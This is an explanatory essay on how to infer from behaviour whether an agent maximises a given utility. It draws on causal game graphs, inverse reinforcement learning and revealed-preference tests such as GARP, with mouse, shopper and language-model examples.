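# Inferring from behaviour whether an agent optimises a given utility

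## What it means to say that an agent optimises a utility

An agent optimises a utility when it chooses, from the actions available to it, whichever makes the expected value of some quantity largest. Economists describe firms this way, with profit as the quantity, and computer scientists describe learning programs this way, with reward as the quantity. A textbook author can stipulate who the agents are and what they maximise, but someone observing a real animal, company or program has to infer from its behaviour whether it maximises anything, and if so, what. One line of research approaches this inference through causal diagrams, on the premise that a system's goal is reflected in how its behaviour would change if its actions had different effects.

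*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a mouse on three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses whether to head left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its final position ($X$) is the side it headed for with probability $p = 0.75$ and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

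Suppose the mouse heads right every time anyone looks. Is it maximising its chance of cheese? Heading right is at any rate the better move. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese in two cases: it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or it slips to the left and the cheese happens to be there instead. Adding up the cases for each move gives

$$EU(\text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

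$$EU(\text{left}) = (1-p)q + p(1-q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30$$

and subtracting one from the other gives the advantage of heading right:

$$\Delta = EU(\text{right}) - EU(\text{left}) = (2p-1)(2q-1) = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$$

Kenton and colleagues list which move is best for which values of $p$ and $q$, but they do not give the formula for $\Delta$. It follows from their set-up, and its sign agrees with their list. Right is best if $p$ and $q are both above one half or both below it. When both are below, the cheese is usually on the left and the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite to the one it heads for, so it should head right. Left is best if one is above one half and the other is below. If either is exactly one half, $\Delta$ is zero and every way of behaving is optimal, including tossing a coin.

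### Decisions, utilities and equilibria

A causal graph has a node for each variable, and an arrow wherever one variable depends directly on another. For the mouse, the graph is $D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$. Diagrams of agents use three kinds of node. A decision node (a square) stands for what an agent chooses, a utility node (a diamond) for what the agent supposedly maximises, and a chance node (a circle) for everything else. In the mouse's graph, $D$ is a decision node, $X$ a chance node and $U$ a utility node. Arrows into a decision node instead show what the agent knows when it chooses. No arrow points into $D$, because the mouse can't see the cheese before it moves.

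Drawing utility as a node is a convention. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) instead defines a utility as a function of the variables. It gives the example of two agents who care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting as many as possible and the other as few as possible. If their utilities were nodes, the two nodes would be logically related, because the value of each determines the other, but arrows in a causal graph represent causal relations. The choice of definition makes no difference in the example with one mouse and one piece of cheese.

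A decision rule maps the information available at a decision to an action, possibly with some randomness, and a policy is the set of all of an agent's decision rules. The mouse has one decision and no information, so its entire policy is a single number $r$, the probability of heading right. Its expected utility, meaning the average of $U$ over slips, cheese positions and its own randomness, is $0.30 + 0.40r$. Regret is the expected utility an agent loses by following its policy instead of the best one, which for this mouse comes to $0.40(1 - r)$. A mouse that always heads right has no regret; a mouse that tosses a fair coin has a regret of 0.20, and its policy is suboptimal. (These figures follow from the definitions and are not in the paper.)

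When there are several agents, what is best for one depends on what the others do. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a job market as its worked example. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire the worker, knowing whether they went to university but not whether they are hard-working. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's utility, while going to university subtracts 1 if they are hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm's utility rises by 3 if it hires a hard worker, falls by 2 if it hires a lazy one, and falls by 1 if it turns a hard worker away.

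A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected utility given the other agents' policies. Suppose no worker goes to university. Hiring then gives the firm an expected utility of 0.5 and rejecting gives −0.5, so the firm's best response is to hire. The worker, who is hired either way, has no reason to get a degree. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is a best response to the other. In another equilibrium of this game, every worker goes to university because the firm hires all graduates and would hire non-graduates with probability at most 3/5. The worker's expected utility is 5 in the equilibrium without degrees and 3.5 in the one with them. So a worker who gets a degree that reveals nothing about temperament may still be making a best response to the firm's policy.

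Nash equilibrium is a fairly weak requirement when agents move in turn. Hammond and colleagues describe two warehouse robots. The first moves quickly or slowly, and may break things if it moves quickly. The second sees how the first moved and then chooses whether to patrol, which repairs any damage but uses energy and can get in the first robot's way. In one Nash equilibrium, the first robot moves quickly and the second would patrol whatever the first does. But after a slow move nothing is broken, and the second robot would get 5 from patrolling and 6 from staying put. Its plan to patrol anyway can be part of a Nash equilibrium only because the first robot never moves slowly, so the second never has to patrol after a slow move. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out, because its policies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame (roughly, every part of the game that the agents could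 play as a game of its own), including subgames the agents never reach.

### Changing the rules or changing one round

The variables $D$, $X$ and $U$ describe what happens in one round, while the numbers $p$, $q$ and $r$ fix how rounds go in general. Mechanised causal graphs give these numbers nodes too. Each object-level variable, which describes something that happens in a round, has a mechanism variable, marked with a tilde, that fixes how it depends on its causes. The plain-language account *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022) labels the mouse's three mechanisms as the policy ($\tilde D$), the iciness ($\tilde X$) and the cheese distribution ($\tilde U$).

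If the cheese distribution changes, a mouse that learns changes its decision rule, so there is an arrow from the mechanism $\tilde U$ to the mechanism $\tilde D$. By the same reasoning, there is one from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. Both run from consequences back to the choice, against the direction of $D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$. Causal modellers usually assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. Altitude affects air temperature, for instance, but the physical law that connects them is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Kenton and colleagues built an algorithm to detect arrows between mechanisms by experiment.

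An experimenter can intervene before or after an agent settles on a policy. Suppose the mouse enters the grid repeatedly and learns only from earlier rounds. An experimenter could move the cheese by changing $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 in all future rounds. This is a mechanism intervention, a change to how a variable is determined, made before the agent settles on a policy and known to the agent. Now $\Delta = 0.5 \times (-0.8) = -0.40$. A mouse that learns of the change switches to the left and still eats in 70% of rounds, while one that keeps heading right eats in 30%.

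Or the experimenter could wait until the habit has formed and put the cheese on the left in a single round. This is an object-level intervention, which comes after the agent has settled on its policy. The mouse heads right as usual and eats only if it slips, with probability 0.25. That is a poor result for the mouse, but it would be a mistake to count it against the hypothesis that the mouse is after cheese. Even a perfect cheese-maximiser would have headed right, since it had no way of finding out about the change. (Again the numbers come from the definitions, applied to the authors' example.)

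Hammond and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions, and they point out that the difference depends on what agents know when they choose, not on the order of moves within the game. Suppose the worker in the job market example has to go to university regardless of temperament. If the firm knows this before it fixes its hiring policy, it hires the graduate, and the worker's expected utility is 3.5. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps its existing policy. The worker may then get either 3.5 or −1.5, because the firm could have had a policy of rejecting graduates in an equilibrium where nobody was going to university.

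An observer needs more than one round to infer a mechanism. To measure the mouse's decision rule, the observer has to watch many rounds, strictly speaking infinitely many, after the learning has settled down. To see whether the rule responds to the cheese, the observer has to repeat this under a different $q$.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The mouse is maximising its chance of cheese" can mean at least three things:

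1. The mouse's behaviour is optimal for $U$: no other policy has a higher expected utility.
2. The mouse behaves as it does because this serves $U$.
3. The mouse would also serve $U$ under changed conditions.

These are easy to confuse. If a mouse always heads right at $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, that establishes only that its behaviour is optimal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If the utility is a low flow of water, no object could do better. But the rock's size has nothing to do with the flow, and the rock would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. They contrast it with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, which would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they describe agents, unlike the rock, as systems whose outputs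 are "moved by reasons".

A mouse could be just like the rock if it had an inborn reflex to turn right (an invented case, like the other variations on the mouse below). At $q = 0.9$ its regret is zero. As long as the cheese stays mostly on the right, no record of its moves, however long, distinguishes it from a mouse that has learned where the cheese is. At $q = 0.1$ its regret is 0.40 per round.

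This matters for definitions that rest on prediction. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines a definition on which a decision is goal-directed towards a utility to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises that utility. Random choice gives the lowest value, and always taking a uniquely optimal action gives the highest. Applied at $q = 0.9$ alone, the definition gives the reflex mouse the highest value. Whether that is a defect depends on which of the three claims one wanted to measure, which the definition as quoted doesn't specify. The paper expresses pessimism about clearing up the conceptual ambiguities in such attributions, and proposes tying any measure of goal-directedness to simulations of social practices. That seems premature for this ambiguity, which goes away once one specifies the conditions under which the prediction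 has to hold.

A system can also behave in a certain way because it serves a goal without being ready to serve that goal in new conditions. A thermostat switches on the heater when the room is cold because someone designed it to keep the room warm. If the heater is replaced with a cooling unit, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent but that the thermostat together with its creation process is one, since designers who knew about the replacement would have built it differently. They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process adapts to changes in what actions lead to, whereas the trained policy, once frozen, generally doesn't. This is reasonable, but it means that we can't say whether a system adapts until we specify where the system ends and how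 long it has to react.

Behaviour also doesn't have to be optimal to happen for the sake of the goal. Suppose a mouse learns which side is better but picks that side only 80% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.62 and its regret 0.08, both at $q = 0.9$ and at $q = 0.1$. Its behaviour still changes with the location of the cheese, unlike the reflex mouse's. Whether such a mouse counts as "serving" $U$ depends on how strictly one takes the word. Hammond and colleagues allow for agents of this kind, which stop looking once no alternative would gain them more than some small amount $\epsilon$, so their regret is at most $\epsilon$.

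Jørgensen and colleagues state the claim about changed conditions strictly. They define something as an agent for a utility if it responds rationally to that utility in every context. A context is a setting of all the other mechanisms, and a rational response is normally a best response. The present conditions are one of the contexts, so this definition also requires an agent's behaviour to be optimal now. If the utility is a constant, every policy is a best response, and even the rock counts as an agent. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its decision rule differs between at least two contexts. The cheese-seeking mouse meets this condition because it heads right at $q = 0.9$ and left at $q = 0.1$, but the rock does not.

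It is hard for an experiment to cover every context, though, and with fewer contexts the mouse may adapt to the cheese without acting for the sake of it. Suppose the mouse doesn't care about cheese but likes to be near a second mouse, which always sits where the cheese usually is. If the experimenter permanently moves the cheese, the second mouse moves with it, and the first learns to go there too. The first mouse would therefore pass any test that varied only $q$. To detect what it is really after, the experimenter would have to think to separate the second mouse from the cheese.

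## What observed choices alone can show

Often an observer can't intervene, for example by moving the cheese, and has only a record of what the agent chose. Even a complete record is consistent with a great many utilities. If a mouse heads right in every round, its behaviour is optimal for getting cheese, but also for a constant utility, as every policy is, and for a utility that assigns 1 to heading right and 0 to heading left. A utility like the last one exists for any deterministic policy, since it can assign 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. So unless the observer restricts which utilities count, every mouse with a deterministic policy maximises some utility, and so does the rock in the pipe.

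### Utilities that fit any behaviour

Computer scientists ran into this problem when they tried to recover goals from behaviour automatically. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the observed behaviour is optimal and look for a reward function (roughly, a utility that the agent collects step by step) that would make it so. A large set of reward functions does this, a problem they call degeneracy. Knowing the whole policy, rather than just sampled runs of it, doesn't help. They suggest picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They also favour simple rewards by penalising those that are non-zero in many states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

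This gets rid of the constant utility, under which the margin is zero. But it doesn't lead the observer to the cheese. With the numbers used earlier ($p = 0.75$, $q = 0.9$), a mouse that wants cheese gains 0.40 by heading right instead of left. Now suppose that the mouse just likes being on the right-hand square. It ends up there with probability 0.75 if it heads right and 0.25 if it heads left, so the margin is 0.50. An observer who goes by the margin would therefore conclude that the mouse likes the square. Changing $q$ doesn't help, because the margin for the square is $2p-1$, while the margin for cheese is the same quantity multiplied by $2q-1$, which is never larger than 1. (This calculation follows from the definitions. Ng and Russell do not discuss the mouse.)

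Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to a utility, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which policy is best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents whose choices are somewhat random because the agents also value randomness itself. They characterise all the rewards that lead to a given policy in one environment, and find that some of the ambiguity goes away if the observer sees the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience. Both remedies rely on knowing how the agent gets from its reward to its behaviour.

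### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair fits an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The observer must infer the pair from $\pi$.

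Without assumptions about the planner, the task is hopeless, and the proof takes one line. Pick any reward you like, and combine it with a planner that outputs $\pi$ no matter which reward it gets. So every reward fits every policy. Here are some pairs that fit the mouse that always heads right, with the regret each implies (again worked out from the definitions):

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses | Regret per round |
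|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Picks the best move | 0 |
| To avoid cheese | Picks the worst move | 0.40 |
| Nothing | Heads right regardless | 0 |
| To head right | Picks the best move | 0 |
| To avoid heading right | Picks the worst move | 1 |

The cheese-avoider that always blunders is one case of a general construction. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$ and therefore $-p(-R) = p(R)$. A perfect maximiser of $R$ and a perfect minimiser of $-R$ therefore do exactly the same thing in every situation. Experiments can't distinguish them either. If the cheese moves to the left, both agents go left, the cheese-lover to get it and the blundering cheese-avoider by mistake.

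Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so a program for any pair that fits needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy. A program for the policy needs only a short addition to become a program for "wants nothing and acts like this" or "wants to act like this". These degenerate pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The blundering cheese-avoider is also about as simple as the competent cheese-lover, because inserting two minus signs takes very little code.

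How much "very little" amounts to depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language that gives the intended pair the shortest description, and they restrict their claims to languages that express operations like negation briefly.

The argument also has a gap, because the intended pair could be as close to the simplest as the degenerate pairs are. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is further away. They argue that a realistic account of human planning contains a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for the job despite centuries of trying.

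These arguments seem weak. Human behaviour is itself complex, so the intended pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way of producing the policy. The pair does specify which actions are mistakes, which the policy does not, but so does any program that produces the policy through a planner and a reward. The same reasoning would also imply, as few people believe, that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, because one can split the history of the universe into "initial conditions" and "laws" in degenerate ways, for instance with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens.

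The pair with the flipped signs is harder to rule out. Suppose that the two minus signs add three bits (an invented number) to its description, and that each extra bit halves the prior probability. The observer then favours the hypothesis that the mouse loves cheese by 8 to 1. A follow-up essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that such odds never change, because the two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the mouse, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help it, since they should put out more cheese if the mouse loves cheese and take it away if the mouse hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a worst-case result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a helper follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward.

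So the observer has to assume something about the planner that the observed choices can't show. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they think people often agree about what others want because they share many of them. The usual assumption, that the agent is good at getting what it wants, rules out the blunderer immediately. But an observer testing whether an agent maximises a given utility can't use that assumption freely, because it would be circular to infer the mouse's utility by assuming that its behaviour is optimal, and then report as a finding that its behaviour is optimal for that utility. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) accept the symmetry in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. On their measure, a policy that minimises a utility can be just as goal-directed as one that maximises it.

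### What varied budgets add

Economists learn more from choices by restricting the utilities they consider. They assume the agent values only the goods it ends up with, which excludes a utility for the act of choosing. They also assume it would always prefer some slightly different bundle, which excludes a constant utility. Then they observe the agent's purchases at many different prices and require a single utility to fit them all.

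A hypothetical shopper has 5 to spend each day on apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and the shopper buys one apple and two pears. On Tuesday an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 1, and the shopper buys two apples and one pear. Each basket cost 5 on the day it was bought, when the other would have cost 4. So on Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and had 1 left for more fruit. If more fruit is better, the shopper must strictly prefer Monday's basket. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's choice shows a strict preference for Tuesday's basket, so no utility that increases with the amount of fruit can fit both choices.

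The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this to any number of purchases. Let $x_t$ be the bundle the agent buys at prices $p_t$, so that it spends $p_t \cdot x_t$. If another observed bundle $x_s$ was affordable at the time, meaning that $p_t \cdot x_s \leq p_t \cdot x_t$, then the choice reveals that the agent likes $x_t$ at least as much as $x_s$. Such comparisons can form chains: if the agent chose $x_t$ over $x_s$ and $x_s$ over $x_r$, it has indirectly revealed that it likes $x_t$ at least as much as $x_r$. GARP requires that whenever $x_t$ comes out at least as good as $x_s$ in this way, directly or through a chain,

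$$p_s \cdot x_t \geq p_s \cdot x_s.$$

When the agent bought $x_s$, $x_t$ must have cost at least as much as $x_s$. The shopper violates this condition by buying a bundle that cost 5 when the other cost 4.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out the theorem that makes this axiom important, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. The following are equivalent for any finite set of purchases:

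1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. We can give each purchase a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ so that any two purchases satisfy $u_s \leq u_t + \lambda_t (p_t \cdot x_s - p_t \cdot x_t)$.
3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility for which every purchase was the best the agent could afford.

We can think of $u_t$ as the utility of the bundle $x_t$, and of $\lambda_t$ as what an extra unit of money was worth to the agent at the time. For the shopper, the inequalities require $u_2 - u_1 \leq -\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \leq -\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \leq -(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$s are positive.

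When the numbers do exist, they give a recipe for the utility. Define

$$U(x) = \min_t \left[ u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \right].$$

The inequalities ensure that $U(x_t) = u_t$. Any bundle $x$ that the agent could have afforded instead of $x_t$ has $p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \leq 0$, so its utility is at most $u_t$. Every purchase was therefore optimal for $U$.

Purchases that violate GARP therefore refute the hypothesis that the agent maximises an increasing utility, because no such utility fits them. If the purchases satisfy GARP, then, as Andrews emphasises, no further test of the same purchases could reject that hypothesis. Requiring concavity, as the third condition does, adds no further restriction, because if any utility with no locally best bundle fits the purchases, a concave one does too.

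However, passing doesn't show which utility the agent maximises. Suppose another shopper buys three apples and one pear on Monday, and one apple and three pears on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost 7 on the other day, so GARP holds. Writing $a$ for apples and $b$ for pears, one utility that fits is the smaller of $a + 2b$ and $2a + b$. Another is approximately $a^{0.37} + b^{0.37}$. If pears cost three times as much as apples, a maximiser of the first would buy only apples, while a maximiser of the second would still buy some pears. If the observer were testing for a particular utility, such as the product $ab$, this shopper would fail. The Monday basket gives a product of 3, but 2.5 apples and 1.25 pears would have given 3.125 for the same money.

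### Measuring how badly choices fail

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that rich data on individuals almost always contain some violations of GARP. Economists therefore also measure how severe the violations are, most often with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, they multiply every budget by a factor $e$ between 0 and 1 before deciding what the agent could have bought instead. The choice of $x_t$ over $x_s$ then counts only if $p_t \cdot x_s \leq e \, p_t \cdot x_t$. The index is the largest $e$ for which no violation remains.

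For the shopper who bought the expensive fruit, the index is 0.8. With prices divided by income, as in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026), every purchase costs 1 and each rejected basket costs 0.8. For any $e$ above 0.8, both comparisons count and contradict each other, but at 0.8 the contradiction disappears.

The index can be 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Suppose an agent buys one apple and three pears when each fruit costs 1, and later buys three apples and one pear when apples cost 2 and pears cost 1. On the first occasion both baskets cost 4, so the agent likes the pear-heavy basket at least as much. On the second occasion the agent paid 7 for the apple-heavy basket when the other cost 5, so it strictly prefers the apple-heavy one, which violates GARP. But shrinking the budgets by any amount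 removes the first comparison, so the index is 1. (The example is constructed, but Andrews describes the flaw.) Suppose instead that the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range, and that the agent always spends its whole budget and responds only to the current prices and income. Andrews proves that such ties then have probability zero and that the index is 1 exactly when GARP holds.

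Another measure is how much money an adversary could extract from the agent. In the Monday and Tuesday example, the adversary could buy each basket at the prices where it costs 4 and sell it to the shopper at the prices where it costs 5, making a profit of 2 on sales of 10. Such measures are positive exactly when GARP fails, though they can jump when the agent's choices change only slightly.

### How often random choices would pass

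Passing the test is evidence of maximisation only if an agent that wasn't maximising anything would probably have failed. Economists call the probability that such an agent fails the power of the test. A standard comparison, associated with a 1987 article by Bronars, is an agent that chooses at random. The power depends on the budgets, so there is no general figure for it.

The shopper's two budgets give a very weak test. Someone who spends all 5 each day on a random mixture of fruit, with every affordable mixture equally likely, would buy between 0 and 5 apples on Monday. Monday's basket would have cost less than 5 on Tuesday only if it contains fewer than 5/3 apples, which has probability 1/3. By symmetry, Tuesday's basket would have cost less than 5 on Monday with probability 1/3. A violation needs both, which has probability 1/9, so the random shopper passes the test 8 times out of 9.

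Random shoppers do even better on the efficiency index. On these two budgets they score 0.98 on average, and 91% of them score at least 0.95. Repeating the budgets makes the test much harder to pass by chance. If the shopper faces each budget ten times, random choices pass only about 3% of the time. All these figures are calculated from the definitions. But if the experimenter raises the shopper's income and leaves prices alone, nobody who spends the whole budget can fail. Any bundle that uses up the larger budget costs more than the smaller one allows, so the two choices can't contradict each other.

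Random choice is also only one alternative to maximising, so a test with high power against it may still fail to detect a fixed rule. A program that always spends half its money on apples and half on pears will pass on any set of budgets, because a maximiser of $ab$ would make the same choices. The program need not represent a goal or compare any options.

### Budget tests of language models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model now several generations old, to divide budgets in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. They scored its choices on the efficiency index and three other measures. According to Andrews, the average efficiency was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people scored in comparable experiments.

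This doesn't settle whether GPT-3.5 was maximising something. Each task involved only two goods, and the number of budgets was fairly small. Andrews accepts that Chen and colleagues showed their tests had enough power for their purposes, but suggests that tests with more goods and budgets may be more demanding. The two-budget test above was far weaker than Chen and colleagues' tests, so its average of 0.98 for random shoppers isn't a fair comparison with 0.997. But it does show that judging an index close to 1 requires knowing what random choices would score on the same budgets. Even a perfect score would leave open whether the model weighed up its options or followed a rule such as splitting the money evenly.

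Other results that Andrews surveys are less favourable. Wen (2025) finds that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist, substantially reduces its compliance with GARP. Seror (2024) tests moral choices and finds that models differ. Tak and colleagues (2026) test the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which characterise agents that maximise expected utility when they choose between gambles. They find widespread violations, though models that use additional reasoning comply substantially better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

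A more basic difficulty, also raised in the survey, is that Afriat's theorem is about one agent facing explicit budgets. In these experiments a prompt stands in for the budget and generated text for the purchase, and it isn't obvious that all the answers come from one agent in the relevant sense. The contradictory fruit purchases could easily come from two perfectly consistent people sharing a wallet, one fond of pears and the other of apples. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model a single role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that role. This is sensible, but a pass would then be evidence only about the model in that role, and a model could pass in every role while maximising something different in each.

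### What to fix before looking at the choices

An observer who picks the utility after seeing the choices can nearly always find one that fits. To test a given utility, the observer should name it in advance and work out what it implies. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* illustrates the range of possible utilities with a mouse, which might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and might want to eat it now or just claim it for later. Some choices would be optimal for one of these utilities and not for another.

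The observer also needs to know which options the agent had. In a budget experiment, the prices and income determine these options. Outside the laboratory, the observer often has to guess them. If the way to the left was blocked, a right turn is not evidence that the agent preferred going right. Even when both ways are open, the options may not differ in utility. The same paper gives the example of a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is then optimal for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as one that is desperately hungry.

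Choices also depend on beliefs. Suppose a mouse hates cheese and wrongly believes that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time. It heads right, and by its own reckoning it gains 0.40 by doing so, exactly what the cheese-lover with correct beliefs gains. Unlike the earlier blunderer, this mouse chooses well given what it believes. The observer can rule it out only by knowing what the mouse has had a chance to learn. (In a game, the relevant beliefs include what each player expects the others to do.) Echenique and Saito have a counterpart to Afriat's theorem that tests beliefs and utility together. As Andrews explains, an agent's portfolio choices satisfy their axiom exactly when some set of probabilities and some increasing, concave utility of money jointly fit those choices, but both could be very different from what the observer had in mind. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*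 (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that uncertainty about beliefs also limits what an observer can predict about an agent's behaviour in new environments, even if the observer may assume that the agent is optimal.

The observer can then work out in advance which agents would fail the test. A mouse that chose left or right at random, with equal probability, would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of turning right ten times in a row. Ten right turns are therefore strong evidence against random choice, but no evidence against a reflex to turn right.

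## Testing by changing what actions lead to

An experimenter who can move the cheese and change the ice can learn things about a mouse that no record of its choices would show. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure that starts from an unlabelled list of variables. The experimenter changes what actions lead to and records which decision rules change in response. The result is a game graph, a causal graph that marks each variable as a decision, a utility or a chance node and shows which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent.

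### Choosing the variables

For the mouse, the variables are its heading ($D$), its final position ($X$), whether it gets the cheese ($U$), and the mechanism for each. Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms. For instance, the experimenter could set the mouse's decision rule by blocking the way to the left. They also advise against variables whose values can rule each other out. "The mouse is on the right" and "the mouse is on the left" are a bad pair because nobody can change one while holding the other fixed.

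*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* (2024) adds that a variable is a good choice if its effects are the same however someone brings it about. Suppose the experimenter can move the cheese by hand, which leaves a smell, or by conveyor belt, which doesn't. If the mouse avoids the side that smells of people, the effect of "the cheese is usually on the left" on its decision rule depends on how the cheese was moved, so the experimenter needs a finer variable.

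### Varying one mechanism at a time

To find out whether a variable $V$ depends directly on a variable $W$, the experimenter fixes all the other variables, sets $W$ first to one value and then to another, and compares the results for $V$. Write $Y$ for the other variables and $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ for setting variables by intervention. There is an arrow from $W$ to $V$ if

$$P(V \mid \mathrm{do}(Y = y, W = w)) \neq P(V \mid \mathrm{do}(Y = y, W = w'))$$

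for at least one choice of $y$, $w$ and $w'$. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out discovery, since $V$ is the only variable that the experimenter leaves alone. They apply it to object-level variables and mechanisms alike.

The mouse's six variables make thirty ordered pairs, most of which are uninteresting. For example, there is an arrow from $D$ to $X$ because sending the mouse to the right makes it more likely to end up there. The interesting pairs are those in which the decision rule might respond. If we hold $q$ at 0.9 and lower $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse usually slips, and the advantage of heading right, $\Delta = (2p-1)(2q-1)$, falls from 0.40 to −0.40. A mouse that learns of the change switches to the left, so there is an arrow from the iciness $\tilde X$ to the decision rule $\tilde D$. Holding $p$ at 0.75 and moving the cheese gives an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde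 D$ in the same way. There are no arrows in the other direction, because making the mouse always head left doesn't change how slippery the ice is or where the cheese is.

Whether the agent responds can depend on the values at which the experimenter fixes the other variables. At $p = 1/2$, for example, $\Delta$ is zero whatever $q$ is, so even a perfect cheese-seeker would have no reason to respond to the cheese. The experimenter therefore has to try many settings of the other variables, and draws the arrow if the agent responds under any of them.

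Holding every other variable fixed also gives the right result for a mouse that only wants to be near a second mouse. If the second mouse is among the variables, the experimenter can keep it on the right while moving the cheese to the left. The first mouse stays on the right, so there is no arrow from the cheese distribution to its decision rule.

### Telling ends from means

A response shows that something matters to the mouse, but not why. The cheese-seeking mouse adapts to the ice as well as to the cheese, although it has no interest in ice, or even in where it ends up, except as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate ends from means by cutting causal links. To cut a link, the experimenter changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable ignores its causes, and makes sure that the agent knows. An edge from a mechanism $\tilde W$ to a mechanism $\tilde V$ is terminal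 if two things are true:

1. $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when nothing depends on $W$ any more.
2. $\tilde V$ no longer responds to $\tilde W$ when nothing depends on $V$ any more.

If the response survives the cut after $W$, the agent must value $W$ for its own sake. If it vanishes with the cut after $V$, the agent must have been choosing $V$ for its consequences. (More exactly, the response has to survive under at least one way of making the cut after $W$, and has to vanish under every way of making the cut after $V$.)

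For the mouse, the experimenter can make either cut by setting $p$ or $q$ to one half. At $q = 1/2$, the mouse's chance of cheese is the same wherever it ends up, and at $p = 1/2$, where it ends up doesn't depend on where it heads.

The edge from the cheese distribution to the decision rule is terminal because nothing depends on $U$, so there is nothing to cut and the response survives. At $p = 1/2$, however, $\Delta$ is zero for every $q$, so the mouse stops responding to the cheese. The edge from the iciness to the decision rule is not terminal. At $q = 1/2$, position has no bearing on cheese and $\Delta$ is zero for every $p$, so the mouse stops adapting to the ice. The procedure therefore treats position as a means. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusions but describe the cuts in words; the values $p = 1/2$ and $q = 1/2$ follow from their definitions.

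A mouse that only likes being in the right-hand square has an advantage of $2p - 1$ from heading right, so it still adapts to the ice at $q = 1/2$ and never responds to the cheese. The terminal edge now comes from the iciness, and the procedure labels position as the utility. Ng and Russell's rule, which picks the reward with the widest margin, would have chosen the square for both mice.

Requiring the response to vanish excludes things that respond to changes, but not for the sake of anything. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that picks content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If the developers fitted that model to past data, a change in how people's opinions react to content also changes the predictions, so there is an arrow into the mechanism of predicted clicks. But nothing in the graph depends on predicted clicks, so there is no link to cut and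 the response doesn't vanish. Predicted clicks are therefore not a decision, though the paper doesn't spell out this step.

The arrow still matters because it continues to the recommender's decision rule. The system adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which the game graph alone doesn't show. Everitt and colleagues earlier concluded from the game graph that such a system has no incentive to influence opinions, though they probably had in mind a different way of building the user model.

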